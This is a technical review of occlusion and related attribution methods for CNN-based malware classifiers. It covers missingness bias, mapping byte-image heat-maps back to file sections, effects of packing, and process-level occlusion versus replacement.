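Most of these fills create out-of-distribution inputs, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people misread the resulting drops in output. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. But training never determined how the model should respond to such inputs, so its response depends heavily on the random starting weights and on settings that the designers chose. The paper also points out that, for a single trained model, the change in features undoubtedly caused the drop. An occlusion map can therefore be accurate about how the model responded and still mislead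 readers about what it learned.

One example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. If a mask symbol that never occurred in training replaces the word, every attribution score is computed by subtracting the same arbitrary number, the model's output for that symbol.

Hase and colleagues also measured how sensitive models were to different ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two text-classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five different ways, and recorded the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask symbol or made the model's attention skip the word. Replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol. Words sampled from a language model, the most realistic fill, regularly left accuracy more than 10 points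 below that of the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure, though, because a plausible new word can change what a sentence means, and then the model *should* change its answer.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, on the results. Its predictions drifted towards a few classes that resembled the pattern of black squares, such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of an image was blacked out, most of the predictions that changed had little to do with what was left. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Filling the squares with mean or random colours caused much the same bias. Blurring them caused less, but people could still roughly make out the subject of a fully blurred photograph, so blurring had not removed the information.

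The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours on 10,000 images and compared the regions it ranked most important for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed barely more than randomly chosen ones would. Removing the regions LIME ranked highest changed the network's predictions about as often as removing randomly chosen ones.

These results are several years old, but they still matter for malware images, where researchers still use small ResNets. They apply more directly to LIME, which removes many regions at once, than to basic occlusion. They also apply to the earlier redundancy check, which overwrites all the low-scoring parts together.

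Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so one can leave patches out without replacing them. Jain and colleagues did this, and the bias largely disappeared. An ordinary CNN can't do this because its filters need a complete grid. MalConv is a partial exception among security classifiers. Its windows never overlap, so one could leave a window out of the max-pooling step without replacing it. This requires access to the network's internals and can remove only whole windows.

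Picard and colleagues measured how far each of 11 fills lowered the network's logits and how far it moved the image, in the network's internal features, from its nearest training example. No fill did well on both measures, and those that removed the most information also produced the inputs farthest from the training data. They propose computing a fill image that brings the activations before the last layer as close to zero as possible. This improved the trade-off, but the image looked very different for each network, so there is probably no fill that is neutral for all networks. For a byte classifier, a fill computed this way would also be unlikely to be a valid program.

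In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the model's output instead of changing the fill. In one of their examples, a model stops detecting a brain tumour when black patches cover other parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, fits a linear correction that moves the logits for inputs with parts removed towards the model's prediction on the intact input. It often matched or beat retraining on medical images, text and tables, but none of the tested models was a CNN.

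For occlusion on malware detectors, MCal may help less than these results suggest. Many detectors have a single output *z*, so the correction has the form $az + b$. With a positive *a*, it can shift and rescale the scores of the altered inputs but can't change their order, so a window that ranked too high because of its fill still does. MCal's training target is also debatable, because it rewards the original prediction even when the removed part was the decisive evidence and the prediction should change.

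### Training with regions removed

Another remedy is to include altered inputs in the training data, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. When they later removed words, the resulting models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the choice of fill made almost no difference. On intact texts, the models were an average of 0.7 points less accurate. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of each image's patches blacked out, and LIME's rankings were then clearly better than random ones.

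The retrained network is a different model, however, and may rely on different evidence. Its maps are only indirect evidence about the original detector, so it makes sense to train this way before deployment and then explain the deployed model. Some researchers also retrain models to test explanations, which is a separate use. Training with gaps may also flatten the maps, because a detector that has learned to recognise malware from half a file can use redundant evidence, and removing any single window may not lower its score much.

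In *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026) provide partial evidence on whether the remedy carries over to malware images. They trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on byte images from 17 malware families, with 1,000 samples per family. In some runs they used a technique called cutout, adding four or eight copies of every training image, each with a black square over 5% to 30% of its area. They placed the squares at random, or used HiResCAM to place them where the network relied least or most on the image.

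Every version of cutout reduced the network's accuracy on intact validation images. Accuracy was 72.83% without cutout, 71.55% with the best version, which used random squares, and 69.54% with the worst, which placed large squares over the regions that HiResCAM ranked highest. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, however, squares over low-ranked regions raised accuracy from 62.65% to as much as 63.51%.

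Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only accuracy. They didn't classify validation images with regions removed or compare explanations before and after cutout. Their network may well have become more robust to black squares, and its occlusion maps may have improved, but the results can't confirm either. The results do indicate that this kind of training lowers accuracy by at least 1.3 points on this dataset, based on one network and three random seeds.

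Using square masks may explain part of the loss. A square in a byte image covers parts of many separate stretches of the file. A black square over zero padding changes nothing, so some of the extra copies may have been nearly identical to the originals. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest masks that follow the file's sections, avoid padding or cover one continuous run of bytes.

Brosolo and colleagues also remove regions, but in the hope of making a classifier harder to manipulate. They permanently cover the parts of malware images that a heat-map scores below 0.3 and train a new classifier on what remains. The new classifier depends on the quality of that heat-map, because any evidence that the original classifier used but the map missed is covered before training.

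## Occlusion maps of malware files

Occlusion scores squares of pixels in a byte image, but analysts work with a program's sections, functions and strings. To use an occlusion map, they have to trace the high-scoring pixels back to bytes in the file. Most classifiers need a resized image, which limits how precisely analysts can do this.

### One file, from bytes to map and back

The usual width of a byte image depends on the file's size, ranging from 32 pixels for files under 10 kB to 1,024 for files over 1 MB, according to *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Rietveldt, 2026). A Windows program of 20,480 bytes gets a width of 64 pixels, so its image has 320 rows. A typical network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software stretches the 64 columns to 224 and squeezes the 320 rows into 224.

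| Part of the file | Contents | Bytes | Rows of the byte image | Rows after resizing (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Metadata | 0–1,023 | 0–15 | 0–11 |
| .text | Code | 1,024–11,263 | 16–175 | 11–123 |
| .rdata | Constants and text strings | 11,264–15,359 | 176–239 | 123–167 |
| .data | Variables | 15,360–16,895 | 240–263 | 168–184 |
| .rsrc | Icons and other resources | 16,896–20,479 | 264–319 | 185–223 |

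Suppose an occlusion run uses the earlier 16 by 16 window and stride of 8, and the highest-scoring 8 by 8 block contains the pixel at column 112 and row 140. Undoing the resizing puts that pixel at column 112 × 64/224 = 32 and row 140 × 320/224 = 200 of the byte image. Its position in the file is then

$$\text{byte offset} = \text{row} \times \text{width} + \text{column} = 200 \times 64 + 32 = 12{,}832$$

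The header lists where each section starts and how long it is. Offset 12,832 is 1,568 bytes into .rdata, so an analyst could begin by reading the strings there.

The block covers only about 26 bytes, in fragments of two or three bytes that lie 64 bytes apart. Its score averages four windows that together span about 2,200 bytes of the file, so the map can narrow the search to about half of .rdata but can't identify a single string.

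Occlusion maps are coarser for large files. In a 2 MB file, one row of the resized image stands for about 9,400 bytes, so a 1,024-byte header fills a ninth of a row and blends with whatever follows it. With nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one original pixel for each new one, only 2.4% of this file's bytes reach the network, and the rest can't affect the score. Heat-maps from a network's last convolutional layer are coarser still. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo and colleagues used HiResCAM maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each row of such a map would cover about 2,900 bytes of the small program and 300,000 bytes of the large one.

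Scoring whole sections avoids some of this false precision. In *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, also a Delft bachelor's thesis, de Jonge (2026) scales the heat-map back to the size of the byte image, averages each row, and then averages the rows of each section. A section that starts at byte *o* and is *s* bytes long is assigned rows ⌊*o*/*W*⌋ to ⌊(*o* + *s*)/*W*⌋, where *W* is the image width and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, .rdata is assigned rows 176 to 240, although row 240 belongs to .data. This extra row has little effect among 65 rows, but it would be one of only nine rows in a 512-byte section.

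Another option is to overwrite one section of the file at a time before drawing the image, so that each score belongs to a known section and doesn't need to be mapped back. The example program would need only five altered copies.

In a third bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, Mitu (2026) tested how much detail the classification needs by training a separate ResNet-18 for each image size on 10,010 unpacked files from 14 classes. Accuracy stayed above 99% down to 8 by 8 pixels, where each pixel would stand for 320 bytes of the example program. A network can evidently tell these families apart from images too coarse to show any particular string or function.

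A network trained on larger images may still use fine detail. When Mitu shrank the test images to 48 by 48 and enlarged them again, the accuracy of a network trained at 224 by 224 was about 40% with nearest-neighbour resizing and close to chance with the two smoother methods.

Mitu also trained a decision tree on 4 by 4 images and traced its most important pixels back to the files. Several fell mostly in executable code, but Mitu warns that this may only reflect where code sits in the image, since it tends to occupy the same part. In the example program, code fills half of the image, so half of randomly chosen pixels would also fall in code.

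### Three methods on fifteen families

In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti (2025) compared occlusion, HiResCAM and SHAP on one malware classifier. They built a dataset, VXZoo, of 15,605 Windows malware files from 2015 to 2022, and used labels from the antivirus company Kaspersky to sort them into 15 classes. The class sizes are very uneven. AntiFW, a catch-all label for Trojans, makes up 37% of the files, while VB, for malicious Visual Basic programs, has only 130 files. The dataset has no benign files, so the maps can explain why the classifier chose one class over another, but not why it would classify a file as malicious.

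Their network has three convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers. It reached 98% accuracy on MalImg and 95% on Big2015, the two standard collections of malware images. They averaged the maps of all the samples in each VXZoo class, then compared these averaged maps by eye, alongside an average image of each class. They don't give the occlusion window size, stride or fill, so nobody can reproduce the maps exactly.

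| Family | What the average maps highlight |
|---|---|
| AntiFW | The header in all three, though HiResCAM favours its left edge and the other two a point just after that |
| Debris | The area right after the header |
| Wabot | Narrow areas in the header and at the end of the file |
| WBNA | The same, but HiResCAM also highlights areas that the other methods don't |
| Expiro, Inject, Parite, Sality | The top and bottom of the image, though SHAP sometimes highlights only one of them |
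| Virut | The top and bottom in HiResCAM, and similar areas in occlusion |
| Elkern | The top and bottom in HiResCAM, nothing recognisable in occlusion |
| Nimnul, VB, Vtflooder | Many places at once, in a pattern distinctive to each family |
| Lamer | No clear pattern |

Debris files have an unusual empty area after the header, so the agreement there is plausible. But if both that area and the fill were black, covering the area alone would not change the input, and occlusion could have highlighted it only through windows that also covered other bytes.

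The disagreement is clearest for Elkern. Redundancy between the two ends of the file could explain it, but Brosolo and colleagues didn't report occluding both together. In *Through the Static*, they traced the HiResCAM map for Elkern, this time from a ResNet50, to the header and the resource section. The resource section contained the strings DVCLAL and PACKAGEINFO, which identify programs built with Delphi, a programming tool. These strings might help an analyst write a signature for the family, but harmless Delphi programs contain them too.

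Other regions were harder to interpret. The hot area for Vtflooder fell between two sections, just before the list of imported functions, and Brosolo and colleagues could only recommend a closer look. For Expiro, the hot area was the end of a section created by UPX, a widely used packer.

The network doesn't classify Lamer badly, so Brosolo and colleagues conclude that it relies on different information in different places for each file. If so, averaging may hide the pattern, because a hundred sharp maps that each peak in a different place have a flat average. Only the individual maps could show whether the methods failed.

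Brosolo and colleagues also find the focus on headers reassuring, because human analysts and other classifiers use headers too. This makes the maps more plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. The agreement between three methods that work differently is better evidence, though comparing averages by eye is a loose test of that agreement.

An earlier comparison, *Towards Interpretable Ensemble Learning for Image-based Malware Detection* (2021), relies even more on appearance. It sets 13 heat-maps of one MalImg sample side by side, including an occlusion map, and favours those whose texture resembles the malware image. One of the favoured maps is made by multiplying the gradient by the input, so it will tend to look like the input whatever the network does.

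### Packed files

Brosolo and colleagues then packed some of the files with UPX and ran others through a tool that replaces instructions with equivalent ones, a process they call morphing. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (how often the network is right when it assigns a file to a family) with recall (what share of that family's files it identifies).

| Training files | F1, original test files | F1, morphed | F1, packed |
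|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.8% | 84.7% | 35.7% |
| With packed and morphed copies added | 87.7% | 85.2% | 51.1% |

The reported loss of accuracy was up to 50%, and another measure in the results, labelled only P, fell from 93.4% to 39.5%. Morphing made little difference, probably because it changes scattered instructions without changing the image's texture.

Only 25% of the files in the original test set could be packed with UPX, and four classes had no packed files at all. The per-family shares that Brosolo and colleagues report in *Through the Static* also imply that about 89% of the original collection was already packed in some way. The fall to 35.7% therefore reflects the effect of an unfamiliar layer of packing on a particular quarter of the files, more than the difference between unpacked and packed malware.

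The maps also changed for packed files, where HiResCAM and SHAP gave less weight to the top of the image and more to the bottom. Brosolo and colleagues attribute this to the overlay, the data after a file's last section, which UPX copies unchanged. Their explanation fits how UPX works, but they didn't test it by removing the overlay.

Rietveldt tested the highlighted regions by removing them. The thesis covers 19,735 samples, 9,725 of them packed, in 12 malware and two benign classes for Windows and Linux. All three Delft theses use the same collection of synthetic malware, which contains no working harmful code. Its families may be more uniform than real ones, and a ResNet-18 trained on the unpacked files classified them perfectly.

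Rietveldt trained a separate network for each of eleven packers. Eight networks reached an average F1 of at least 0.992. The three for UPX settings reached only 0.947, 0.863 and 0.796, and all of that drop came from four Linux botnet families.

Networks worked on files from an unfamiliar packer only if the packer left most of the file's layout intact. In this collection, six packers change the code but leave the other sections alone. Four of them encrypt the code by XOR, which combines each byte with a key, and two compress it with zip or zlib. A network trained on unpacked files scored between 0.65 and 0.74 on files from these six packers, but 0.10 or less on files from UPX, MPRESS or Mangle, which rearrange the whole file.

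### Removing sections, with and without a fair control

ScoreCAM, which uses the network's activation maps as masks, still highlighted the code section after encryption or compression. Rietveldt tested whether the classification depended on that section by overwriting whole sections with random noise and, as a control, overwriting a randomly chosen region of the same size. The table gives the average F1 after overwriting.

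| Removed region | Unpacked files | Encrypted code | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Random region of the same size | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Data | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Random region of the same size | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Removing compressed code had no measurable effect, although ScoreCAM had highlighted it. Removing the data sections hurt performance more than the control did, especially in files with encrypted code. Rietveldt concludes that the network relies on the untouched data when the code is obscured, and that a highlighted region isn't necessarily one the network needs.

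The second conclusion is slightly less certain than it seems, because the network may respond to the grainy texture of compressed data, which filling the occluded regions with noise would preserve. Rietveldt acknowledges that networks trained on compressed code may tolerate noise unusually well. Repeating the test with zeros instead of noise would show whether the texture matters.

Rietveldt describes the network's reliance on code in unpacked files as minimal, but removing the code lowered F1 from 1.00 to 0.67. Removing a random region of the same size lowered F1 further, because code is usually the largest section and a random region that large almost inevitably includes other important parts. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that the network depends less on code than on an equal amount of the file chosen at random. Removing the Windows header left F1 at 1.00, but so did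 removing any region that small, so the test can't distinguish the header from the rest of the file.

Comparing shared and random encryption keys provides a further check. If every file has the same key, identical code produces identical encrypted bytes, which a network can learn. With a rolling key, which changes from byte to byte, removing the encrypted code lowered F1 to 0.88 when all files shared the key and to 0.98 when each had a random one. With simple XOR, F1 fell to 0.95 and 0.98 respectively, a difference within the variation between test runs.

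In a thesis, de Jonge trained a ResNet-18 on the 10,010 unpacked files, where it reached 99.93% accuracy, and ranked the sections of each family by Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For Windows files, all three methods gave their highest average scores to .rdata, .data and .eh_frame. Overwriting the top three sections with zeros reduced accuracy to below 50% for every method, and noise gave similar results. The test had no control that overwrote the same number of bytes elsewhere in the files.

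The control was to rank the sections at random and remove the top ones, with results averaged over five repetitions. Removing three random sections left accuracy at roughly 70%, so the methods' rankings contain some information. But removing three large sections would also have a larger effect than removing three random ones. De Jonge found only weak correlations between a section's size and its score, from 0.01 for LIME to 0.13 for SHAP. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many bytes the top three sections contained compared with the random three.

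De Jonge also removed the sections with the lowest scores, which should not reduce accuracy. Removing two left accuracy above 99.8%, but removing the three that Grad-CAM scored lowest cut it to 64.3%, a larger drop than removing random sections caused. Grad-CAM had evidently given low scores to something the network relied on. SHAP did better, with accuracy at 85.7% after its five lowest-scoring sections were removed.

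The high score of .eh_frame is awkward because the compiler generates this section, which describes how to unwind function calls after an error. De Jonge suspects that the network uses it to identify the compiler and narrow down the family, which would be a shortcut. Alternatively, the network may be detecting how many functions a program has and how long they are, since the section normally has an entry for each function.

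Some of the score given to .eh_frame may come from neighbouring sections. The GCC compiler's Windows tools usually place .data, .rdata and .eh_frame next to each other, and a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map can hardly separate adjacent sections in a 20 kB file. The rankings also include .bss, which normally occupies no space in the file, so its score must come from other bytes.

The two theses are also hard to reconcile. When Rietveldt removed a group of sections that includes .data and .rdata from unpacked files in the same collection, F1 fell only to 0.96. Removing the group that includes .eh_frame left F1 at 1.00. Yet removing the top three sections in de Jonge's rankings more than halved accuracy.

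Redundancy between the data sections and .eh_frame could explain part of the gap. The top three also differ between families, and in Linux files they may include code. The networks differ too, since Rietveldt trained on randomly mirrored images, which reverse the order of the bytes in each row. Removing the same sections from both networks, singly and together, would narrow down the possible explanations.

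A better control would match both size and location. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that training masks could cover high- or low-scoring regions within one chosen section. Similarly, the control here could be an unhighlighted part of .rdata that is the same size as the highlighted part.

### Networks that read the bytes directly

Networks such as MalConv read a file's bytes in sequence, so researchers can match a score to its place in the file without reversing a resize. Three early studies of such networks disagreed about where in the file the evidence is.

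In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) used occlusion to find the most important stretch of a file. They overwrote each half of the file in turn with random bytes or a stretch of a benign program, selected the half whose replacement lowered the classifier's score more, and repeated the process on that half until the stretch was no longer than 2,048 bytes. For a 1 MB file, this takes about 18 classifier runs, compared with 512 for a 2,048-byte window moved across the file without overlaps.

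Fleshman and colleagues tested two models, MalConv and a simpler one that looks for short byte sequences, on 40,000 malicious files. Removing the stretch hardly changed either model's accuracy, and the simpler model's verdict changed for only 0.13% of the files. They infer that both models use evidence from throughout the file and that few files have all their malicious content in one small place.

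The inference is weaker for MalConv because they ran the search only on the simpler model, and the region that matters most to one model may matter little to the other. They also counted changed verdicts instead of drops in the score, so they could have missed a region that contributed a great deal to a confident verdict. A 2,048-byte region overlaps at most six of MalConv's 500-byte windows, so many other windows could still supply the strongest responses. The result is consistent with evidence that is either spread out or repeated in several places.

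In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads 1 MB. Their reference input was an empty file, consisting entirely of the special value MalConv uses to pad short files. A file of zeros was less suitable because the network gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

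The main headers received more attribution than the code section, which still received a large share. Some also went to the DOS header, a relic at the start of every Windows program. Modern Windows reads only two values there, the marker that identifies the file type and the pointer to the main headers. Demetrio and colleagues conclude that MalConv had learned a misleading association between the form of the headers and the label. If so, the map faithfully shows a flaw in what the network learned.

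This is consistent with the occlusion result, because the headers can have the largest share of the attribution even if no single stretch of 2,048 bytes is enough to change most verdicts.

In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) studied a deeper network with five convolutional layers, which reads the first 100 kB of a file. They trained versions of it on 7 to 16 million files, then applied GradientSHAP to six files from three ransomware families. GradientSHAP is a relative of integrated gradients that compares the input with many sampled files instead of one reference.

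The influential bytes were spread across the whole input, and many corresponded to features that experts already build into detectors. Evidence for malware included a checksum set to zero, a missing digital signature, and the names of certain imported functions. The first convolutional layer also responded to sequences of machine instructions, but these weren't among the features that determined the final score.

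One of the strongest signs of a benign file was the Rich header, a block of encrypted data that only Microsoft's linker adds. The network could hardly have decoded its contents, but Coull and Gardner think it detected the block from the position of the text that follows, and so identified the tool that built the program. This would be a useful clue because much malware is built with other tools, although it is not evidence of what a program does.

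Coull and Gardner attribute the difference between their findings and those of Demetrio and colleagues to the depth of their network and the amount of training data. Both are plausible reasons, but the studies also differ in attribution method, reference input and the length of file the network reads. Applying one method to both networks, with the same files and the same reference, would separate these explanations.

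## Occlusion and replacement of processes and network packets

Deciding which bytes of a program file belong together takes some work, but each row of a process matrix is already a unit. The harder decision for a process matrix is which values to put in a row after removing its process.

### From a running machine to a matrix

Abdelsalam and colleagues (2018) built such matrices by running malware on virtual machines (simulated computers that share a cloud provider's hardware) and recording performance figures for each process. Brown, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Automated Machine Learning for Deep Learning based Malware Detection*, report that this early work reached 89.5% accuracy with a shallow CNN.

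*CNN Analysis on Security Data* (Klepetko, 2022), a dissertation that includes joint papers with Ram Krishnan, describes a dataset of this kind in detail. The data came from a small three-tier web service running on virtual machines, with web servers, application servers and a database. Halfway through each run, the experimenters injected malware into an application server. The 114 runs produced 31,064 matrices, about half of which count as infected.

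Each matrix holds up to 150 processes. The 35 metrics include processor time, memory, disk reads and writes, network traffic, threads and open files. Categorical metrics, such as whether a process is running or sleeping, take up one column per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies, so the matrix has 75 columns in total.

If the label depends only on the time of injection, a snapshot can be labeled infected while the malware is doing nothing visible. The data include more than 29 million process records, or over 900 for each 150-row matrix, so some rows presumably combine several records, for instance from copies of the same program. Blanking such a row removes all the copies at once.

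Later networks scored higher on such data. *Analyzing CNN Based Behavioural Malware Detection Techniques on Cloud IaaS* (2020) compares various CNNs on similar process-level measurements. Brown and colleagues report that a later study by McDole and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy using state-of-the-art CNNs on the same data as the early work.

Brown and colleagues also cite a recurrent network that reads the processes as a sequence and reached 99.61% accuracy on the same data. It has no two-dimensional filters, so good detection evidently doesn't require them.

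### Blanking a row and replacing it

Let *d*(*X*) be the malicious logit minus the benign logit for matrix *X*. Process occlusion works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact matrix and record *d*.
2. Overwrite one process's whole row with the values that the dataset uses for an empty row.
3. Run the classifier again and subtract the new *d* from the original.
4. Restore the row and repeat for every other process.

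Empty rows are a better fill here than zeros are in a program file, because machines with fewer than 150 processes leave some rows empty anyway. However, if the matrix lists processes one after another, the empty rows in the training data are all at the bottom, and occlusion can create a gap in the middle that the network wasn't trained on. This problem doesn't arise if the matrix reserves a fixed row for each program, because occluding a program then leaves the same gap as when it isn't running.

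Process replacement puts a benign process in the row instead:

1. Run the classifier on the intact matrix and record *d*.
2. Choose several donor records from snapshots of clean machines. A familiar program can have its own clean records as donors. An unfamiliar process has none, so someone has to choose an ordinary process to stand in for it.
3. Copy one donor's whole record over the row, run the classifier again and subtract.
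4. Repeat with the other donors and average the differences.
5. Restore the row and move on to the next process.

For process *i* and donors $b_1$ to $b_K$, the two scores are

$$O_i = d(X) - d(X_{i \leftarrow \text{empty}}) \qquad R_i = d(X) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(X_{i \leftarrow b_k})$$

With 150 processes and 20 donors for each, occlusion takes 151 classifier runs and replacement takes 3,001.

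Copying a whole record keeps its metrics consistent with each other. Changing single cells can easily give a process more resident memory (the part held in physical memory) than virtual memory, which is impossible, or leave it with no status at all. Even when whole records are copied, different records can still be inconsistent with each other, for example if their processor shares add up to more than the machine has.

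The following example is invented. A detector adds up two metrics over all the processes on a machine:

$$d = 0.05 \times \text{processor use (\%)} + 0.2 \times \text{data sent (MB per minute)} - 8$$

The machine runs a web server, a database and an injected program that is sending out stolen data. The donors for the web server and the database are their own records from a clean snapshot. The donor for the injected program is an ordinary logging service.

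| Process | Processor use, data sent | Donor's processor use, data sent | Drop in *d* when blanked | Drop in *d* when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 60, 10 | 50, 7.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Injected program | 10, 15 | 2, 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Database | 20, 2.5 | 20, 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The intact machine has a *d* of 2, so the detector raises an alert. Occlusion ranks the web server first because the server is the busiest process. The server is almost as busy on a clean machine, so replacement ranks the injected program first instead.

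The occlusion result shows that the detector would not have raised the alert if the web server's row had been empty, but this doesn't mean the web server behaved unusually. The replacement result is more useful for triage. It shows that the detector would still have raised the alert if the web server had looked as it does on a clean machine, but not if the injected program had looked like the logging service.

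However, the new ranking comes from matching the donors to the programs, not from the realism of the records. If the logging service were the donor for every row, the drops would be 4.5, 3 and 1, and the web server would rank first again. A paper that reports process replacement should therefore include the method used to choose the donors.

Both methods change one row and hold the others fixed, so neither predicts what would happen if the analyst stopped a process. Stopping the web server, for example, would also leave the database mostly idle, which would change the database's row.

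### Malware that works through another process

Suppose the injected program in the example sends its data through the web server. The web server then sends 25 MB per minute and the injected program sends nothing, but *d* is still 2 because the totals haven't changed. Blanking gives the web server 8 and the injected program 0.5, while replacement gives them 4 and 0. The web server now ranks first under both methods, even with a well-matched donor.

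Both maps are accurate, because the detector's evidence is in the web server's row. But an analyst who stops the top-ranked process will take down the website and leave the malware running.

A faithful occlusion map can highlight processes other than the malware whenever the malware changes what they do. Malware may slow other processes down by using up the processor, or make them read and write more. Brown and colleagues note that monitoring a whole system can capture such effects on adjacent processes, and these effects help detection. A program that hides from the process list has no row in the input, so a faithful map of that machine can only highlight the processes the program disturbs.

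It seems safer to treat the top-ranked process as a starting point for investigation. An analyst can check what launched it, what it launched and which processes it exchanges data with. Replacing two connected processes together would show whether the alert depends on their combined activity.

### Row order

A CNN's filters combine neighbouring rows, so the order of the processes can affect both the verdict and its explanation. Klepetko trained networks on 252 combinations of row and column order, including 100 random ones and others that sorted processes by name, process number or family relationship.

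Some of the orderings placed correlated metrics or processes side by side, to imitate how neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other. The procedure starts with the metric that has the highest total correlation with the others. It then repeatedly takes the remaining metric that correlates most strongly with either end of the line and attaches it to that end. For processes, Klepetko calculated the correlation separately for each metric and summed the results.

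The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% when half of the snapshots are infected.

| Network | Average over all orders | Worst order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 94.35% | 87.66% | 98.68% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.85% | 50.31% | 99.99% |
| Xception | 99.70% | 96.32% | 99.92% |
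| MobileNet | 95.87% | 58.92% | 99.82% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.53% | 96.36% | 99.87% |

ResNet-18's performance ranged from no better than guessing to nearly perfect depending on the order of the processes and metrics, while Xception and DenseNet-121 did well with almost any order. Grouping correlated metrics raised every network's average score, including that of the small, early LeNet-5, though often only slightly. Grouping correlated processes helped four networks and hurt ResNet-18 and MobileNet. Sorting processes by name, number or family relationship did no better than a random order.

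It isn't clear how much of the range in ResNet-18's results is due to order. Its best and worst results used the same random row order with different column orders. The column order from the worst result also scored 99.97% with a different row order. So neither order is bad on its own, and either the combination matters or some training runs failed. Training each combination several times from different random starting weights would distinguish between these explanations.

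*Investigating Convolutional Neural Networks Using Spatial Orderness* finds that extra convolutional layers can be counterproductive on data without spatial order, which is a reason to expect some effect.

Each order produces a different trained network. Two of these networks can detect malware equally well while relying on different processes, so an occlusion map from one isn't evidence of which processes the other relies on.

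### Why whole rows work better than coarse maps

Klepetko and Krishnan applied gradient saliency, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM to try to see what the networks had learned. They used one benign and one infected snapshot, under the best and worst order for each network. The networks classified both snapshots correctly every time.

The saliency maps are hard to read. For Inception-V3's worst row order, Klepetko notes that the infected snapshot's map has a denser concentration of insignificant pixels, but this doesn't point to any process. A process matrix has no visible object to check the bright areas against, and the bright areas move when the row order changes.

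The CAM methods also have low resolution. Klepetko's MobileNet passes 8,192 values from 1,024 activation maps to its final stage, so each map has eight cells, four down and two across. Each 75 by 75 half of the matrix therefore gets a 2 by 2 map, in which one cell covers roughly 37 processes and 37 metrics. Inception-V3 is coarser still, with three cells for the whole matrix. Software usually enlarges these maps smoothly to the size of the input, which makes them look more precise than they are, but the enlarged maps still can't show which of the roughly 37 processes in a cell mattered. ScoreCAM has the same limit if it takes its masks from such a layer.

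Klepetko later built MiCAM, which draws a map for every layer and arranges the maps in a diagram of the network. Early layers have finer maps, but DenseNet-121 has 429 layers to look through, counting the pooling and other steps between convolutions. MiCAM combines activations using the filters' weights and biases rather than their effect on the class score. It can show what a layer responds to, but a strong response in an early layer may not affect the verdict.

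Whole-row occlusion avoids the resolution limit of the last layer because it changes one known row of the input and measures only the resulting drop in the output.

The drop can still depend on the neighbouring rows. In the LeNet-5 that Klepetko used for processes, the first filters cover three rows each. After two rounds of filtering and pooling, each remaining value depends on ten consecutive rows, so blanking one process changes values that also depend on its neighbours.

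For example, a filter might subtract each process's processor use from that of the process listed above it. If a web server at 60% is listed above a backup program at 55%, the filter outputs 5. Blanking the backup program raises this to 60. If the network treats large contrasts as a sign of malware, *d* rises, and the backup program appears to count against malware. If an idle process were listed above the backup program instead, blanking the program would change the filter's output from −55 to 0. Each score is a correct measurement, but only for the process in that position.

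Replacement reduces the problem when the donor resembles the original. A backup program at 50% would change the filter's output only from 5 to 10. Another check is to train several networks on different row orders and see which processes rank highly in all of them, since a process that ranks highly because of its neighbour in one order is unlikely to have the same neighbour in the others. This is practical for small networks. Klepetko trained LeNet-5 on 146 orders of packet data in about 300 hours, or around two hours each. However, the results would show what such networks tend to rely on, which may differ from what an organisation's deployed network relies on.

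With a recurrent network, an analyst can remove the process entirely if the network was designed to accept sequences of any length. The analyst then doesn't have to choose a replacement, but the removal still changes the context for every later process.

### The injected process as the right answer

Direct tests of process occlusion and process replacement seem to be very rare, and published comparisons of the two on the same process matrices are hard to find. The case for either method therefore rests mostly on how it works and on results from other kinds of data.

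The injection experiments are unusually well suited to testing occlusion and replacement. The experimenters know which program they injected and when, so if they also logged its process numbers, they know which rows of each infected matrix belong to it. A test could rank all the rows by occlusion or replacement and record how often an injected process comes first. On a machine with 100 processes, a random ranking would put a single malicious process first 1% of the time.

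A high rate would be directly useful to analysts, but a low rate would be harder to interpret because the network may have relied on something else, such as the overloaded web server. In that case, a map would score poorly for accurately showing what the network used, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue about human-made labels.

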